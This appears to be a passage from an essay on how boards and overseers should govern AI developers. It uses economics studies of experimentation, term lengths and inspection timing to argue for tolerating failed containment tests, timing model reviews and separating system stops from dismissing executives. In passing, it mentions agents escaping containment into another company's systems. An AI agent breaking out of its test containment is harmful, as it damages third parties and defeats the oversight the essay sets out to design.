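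In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso models a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one that might be better. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it shows whether it is worth keeping. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging such trials tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

For example, suppose a developer's usual method of containing agents works in 60% of test rounds, and a new design is equally likely to work always or never. Over two rounds, the usual method succeeds 1.2 times on average. A developer that tries the new design first, and returns to the usual method if it fails, can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 successes.

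Suppose the board dismisses the chief executive if the first round fails. She has a 60% chance of keeping her job with the old method and 50% with the new one, so she never tries the new one. If the board judges only the second round, her chances are 60% with the old method and 80% with the new one, so she tries it.

The public has to be able to bear the failures, though. In Manso's model the employer loses some output when a trial fails, while a failed containment design can let agents into another company's systems. A board should forgive failures much more readily when the test has no route to the internet.

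### What happened when politicians got longer terms

Argentina has twice used lotteries to decide how long members of its national legislature would serve. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once, and a public draw gave half the members two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. In 2001 a similar draw gave senators terms of two, four or six years. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) compares how hard legislators with different term lengths worked. Since the terms were assigned by chance, the groups should otherwise have been alike.

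Argentine legislators with longer terms did more in their first two years, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. In the lower house, committee attendance was 51% among members with two-year terms and about 6 percentage points higher among those with four-year terms. The members with four-year terms also introduced almost twice as many bills that passed. On a combined measure of effort, members with longer terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate.

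Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that politicians with longer terms worked harder because people put more into their work when they expect to be there for the results. The evidence suggests that the difference wasn't due to politicians with short terms being busy campaigning. Senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms during a period when neither group was campaigning, and in the lower house the gap didn't widen as the election approached.

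*Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2016) studied similar lotteries in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where state senators draw terms of two or four years after redistricting. Senators with two-year terms abstained from more votes and introduced fewer bills than those with four-year terms. They also raised and spent more campaign money, and they did not seem any more responsive to their constituents. Titiunik warns that the study compares senators within the same chamber, so it can't show directly what would happen if everyone's term became longer.

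Both studies measure activity, and a legislator can attend every meeting without achieving much. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) examines what executives did with public money. Between 1941 and 1992, 21 American states extended their governors' terms from two years to four. The researchers compared each state, over the ten years before and after its change, with states that had not yet made the change.

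State spending fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of the state's income, from an average of 7.4%. The savings came mainly from running costs, with no detectable cut in investment such as roads. Longer terms also seem to have attracted better-qualified candidates, who were about 18 percentage points more likely to have a university degree. Spending fell more in states with close elections and in those where more families had owned a radio in 1930, which suggests that informed voters and a real chance of losing still helped restrain spending by governors with longer terms.

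In election years, governors with four-year terms spent about as much as those with two-year terms, but they spent less in the years between. This looks very much like preparing for an inspection on a known date.

As with the earlier studies of governors, it is debatable whether lower spending is better. There is also contrary evidence. *The Fiscal Effects of Political Tenure*, by Cintolesi, Iorio and Mattozzi, finds that across many democracies, a party that has accumulated 10% more time in power spends 0.23 percentage points of GDP more and runs a larger deficit. The two results are compatible, because one concerns the time between elections and the other concerns the total time a party has governed. Leaders may need a few years to do good work, but that does not mean they are entitled to stay for twenty.

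This is an argument against making an AI company leader's job depend on each year's results. Under Delaware's default rule, directors serve one-year terms, which are shorter than any in these studies. Such short terms do little harm if shareholders routinely re-elect directors, but they could be harmful if each vote were a serious test.

### Keeping up with the models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after the public launch of GPT-5.6. At that rate, a yearly review would cover one model in six. The table uses the formulas of Varas and colleagues to show how much this matters. It keeps their other example values and varies only how often quality is liable to change.

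| | About once a year (λ = 1) | About ten times a year (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between fixed inspections | 16.5 months | 8 weeks |
| Average gap between random inspections | 3.2 years | 4.7 months |

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI developer, so the exact dates mean little. But the gap between reviews shrinks almost in proportion to how fast quality changes, so an interval that works for a restaurant or a school could be useless here. Varas and colleagues also find that random inspection becomes the best policy when quality changes extremely fast and inspections are correspondingly cheap, because fixed dates then mostly reward last-minute preparation.

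More frequent reviews help only if reviewers can finish checking one model before the next arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two numbers, or "clocks", for each new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, or how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with contents fixed in advance. The review would establish what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

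They are most concerned about what they call review debt, which a developer builds up by training or releasing a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important questions left over from the previous one. Suppose a developer releases a model every 8 weeks, starting in week 0, and its only review team needs 12 weeks for each. By week 48 the developer has released seven models and the team has reviewed four. A second team would clear the backlog, but each report would still arrive four weeks after the next model's release. Adding more teams wouldn't remove that delay, so the developer would have to review each model faster or wait longer before releasing the next one.

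Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to announce in advance what must be finished before the next major step, such as certain tests or the review of a serious incident. They would let a developer proceed despite a known uncertainty if it explicitly accepted that uncertainty. This is sensible because some questions may take years to answer, but a company in a hurry could accept almost any uncertainty.

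The proposal makes only modest claims for the two numbers. Nothing special happens when checking takes as long as building, and a proper review need not be the quicker of the two. A review's length also doesn't show how good it is. Companies will have reasons to manipulate both figures, for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would do the timing, but developers would have to time themselves until one exists.

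The Hugging Face incident suggests that a third number is worth recording, the time a company takes to understand a warning. OpenAI took about two months, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, although one incident can't establish a normal delay. Unlike the two clocks, this number would also cover models that a developer never intends to release.

### Stopping quickly and removing slowly

Some harms can't be undone. If thieves copy a model's weights, or a developer publishes them, no later decision can bring them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such a decision can be controlled only before it is made. This is a strong reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it applies much more clearly to stopping a system than to dismissing the people who run it.

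An overseer should act when p × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the suspicion is correct, H is the harm that acting would then prevent, and C is the harm that acting would cause. Suppose a break-in at another company would do 50 units of harm, and pausing a test for a week would do 1. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 2%. Now suppose replacing the chief executive would do 20 units of harm through disruption, and would prevent 40 units of later harm if she is careless but none if she is careful. The board should replace her only if it is more than 50% sure that she is careless. What responders found on 27 June could easily have been enough to justify pausing the test without being nearly enough to justify replacing the chief executive.

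The two decisions also differ in how easily overseers can correct them. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, the company has lost a week. But a board that wrongly dismisses a chief executive may not get her back, or its directors may lose their own seats, as most of those who dismissed Altman did. A board is more likely to make this mistake if it acts after every bad result.

Another argument for waiting is that rivals may gain. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company which pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, while the world would be no safer. This is a serious objection to a long halt in training, but a much weaker one to stopping one kind of test for a few days, which customers would not notice.

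Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, also gives a reason to dismiss people quickly. In the paper's model, the best way to sustain effort is to watch for rare but informative bad news and dismiss the person as soon as it arrives. The overseer can make the news informative by designing the monitoring in advance. A board dealing with an accident starts with whatever evidence the accident left, so it needs time to work out what that evidence means. Once it has, Wong's result is a reason to dismiss the person promptly.

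Waiting can be dangerous if the leader under suspicion can restart the system or influence the inquiry. The board could take those powers away from her while it investigates, much as American bank regulators can suspend an executive before a hearing. If she destroys records or ignores an order to stop the system, that is misconduct, and the board need not wait for a judgement on her performance.

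Keeping decisions about stops separate from decisions about the chief executive's job should also make stops easier to order. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that any worker at Toyota can pull a cord that halts the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. If every stop put the chief executive's job in question, she would have a reason to discourage her staff from calling one, and anyone who called one would be accusing their boss.

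A leader who never suffers for a stop may rely on other people to catch her mistakes. The board should therefore later examine the stops, including why each was necessary and whether her own staff or an outsider called it. It also needs a deadline, because bank supervisors with discretion often waited too long. With a 90-day deadline, a stop at OpenAI on 27 June would have given the board until 25 September to establish why the company's leaders had not heard about the message board and to decide whether to keep those leaders.
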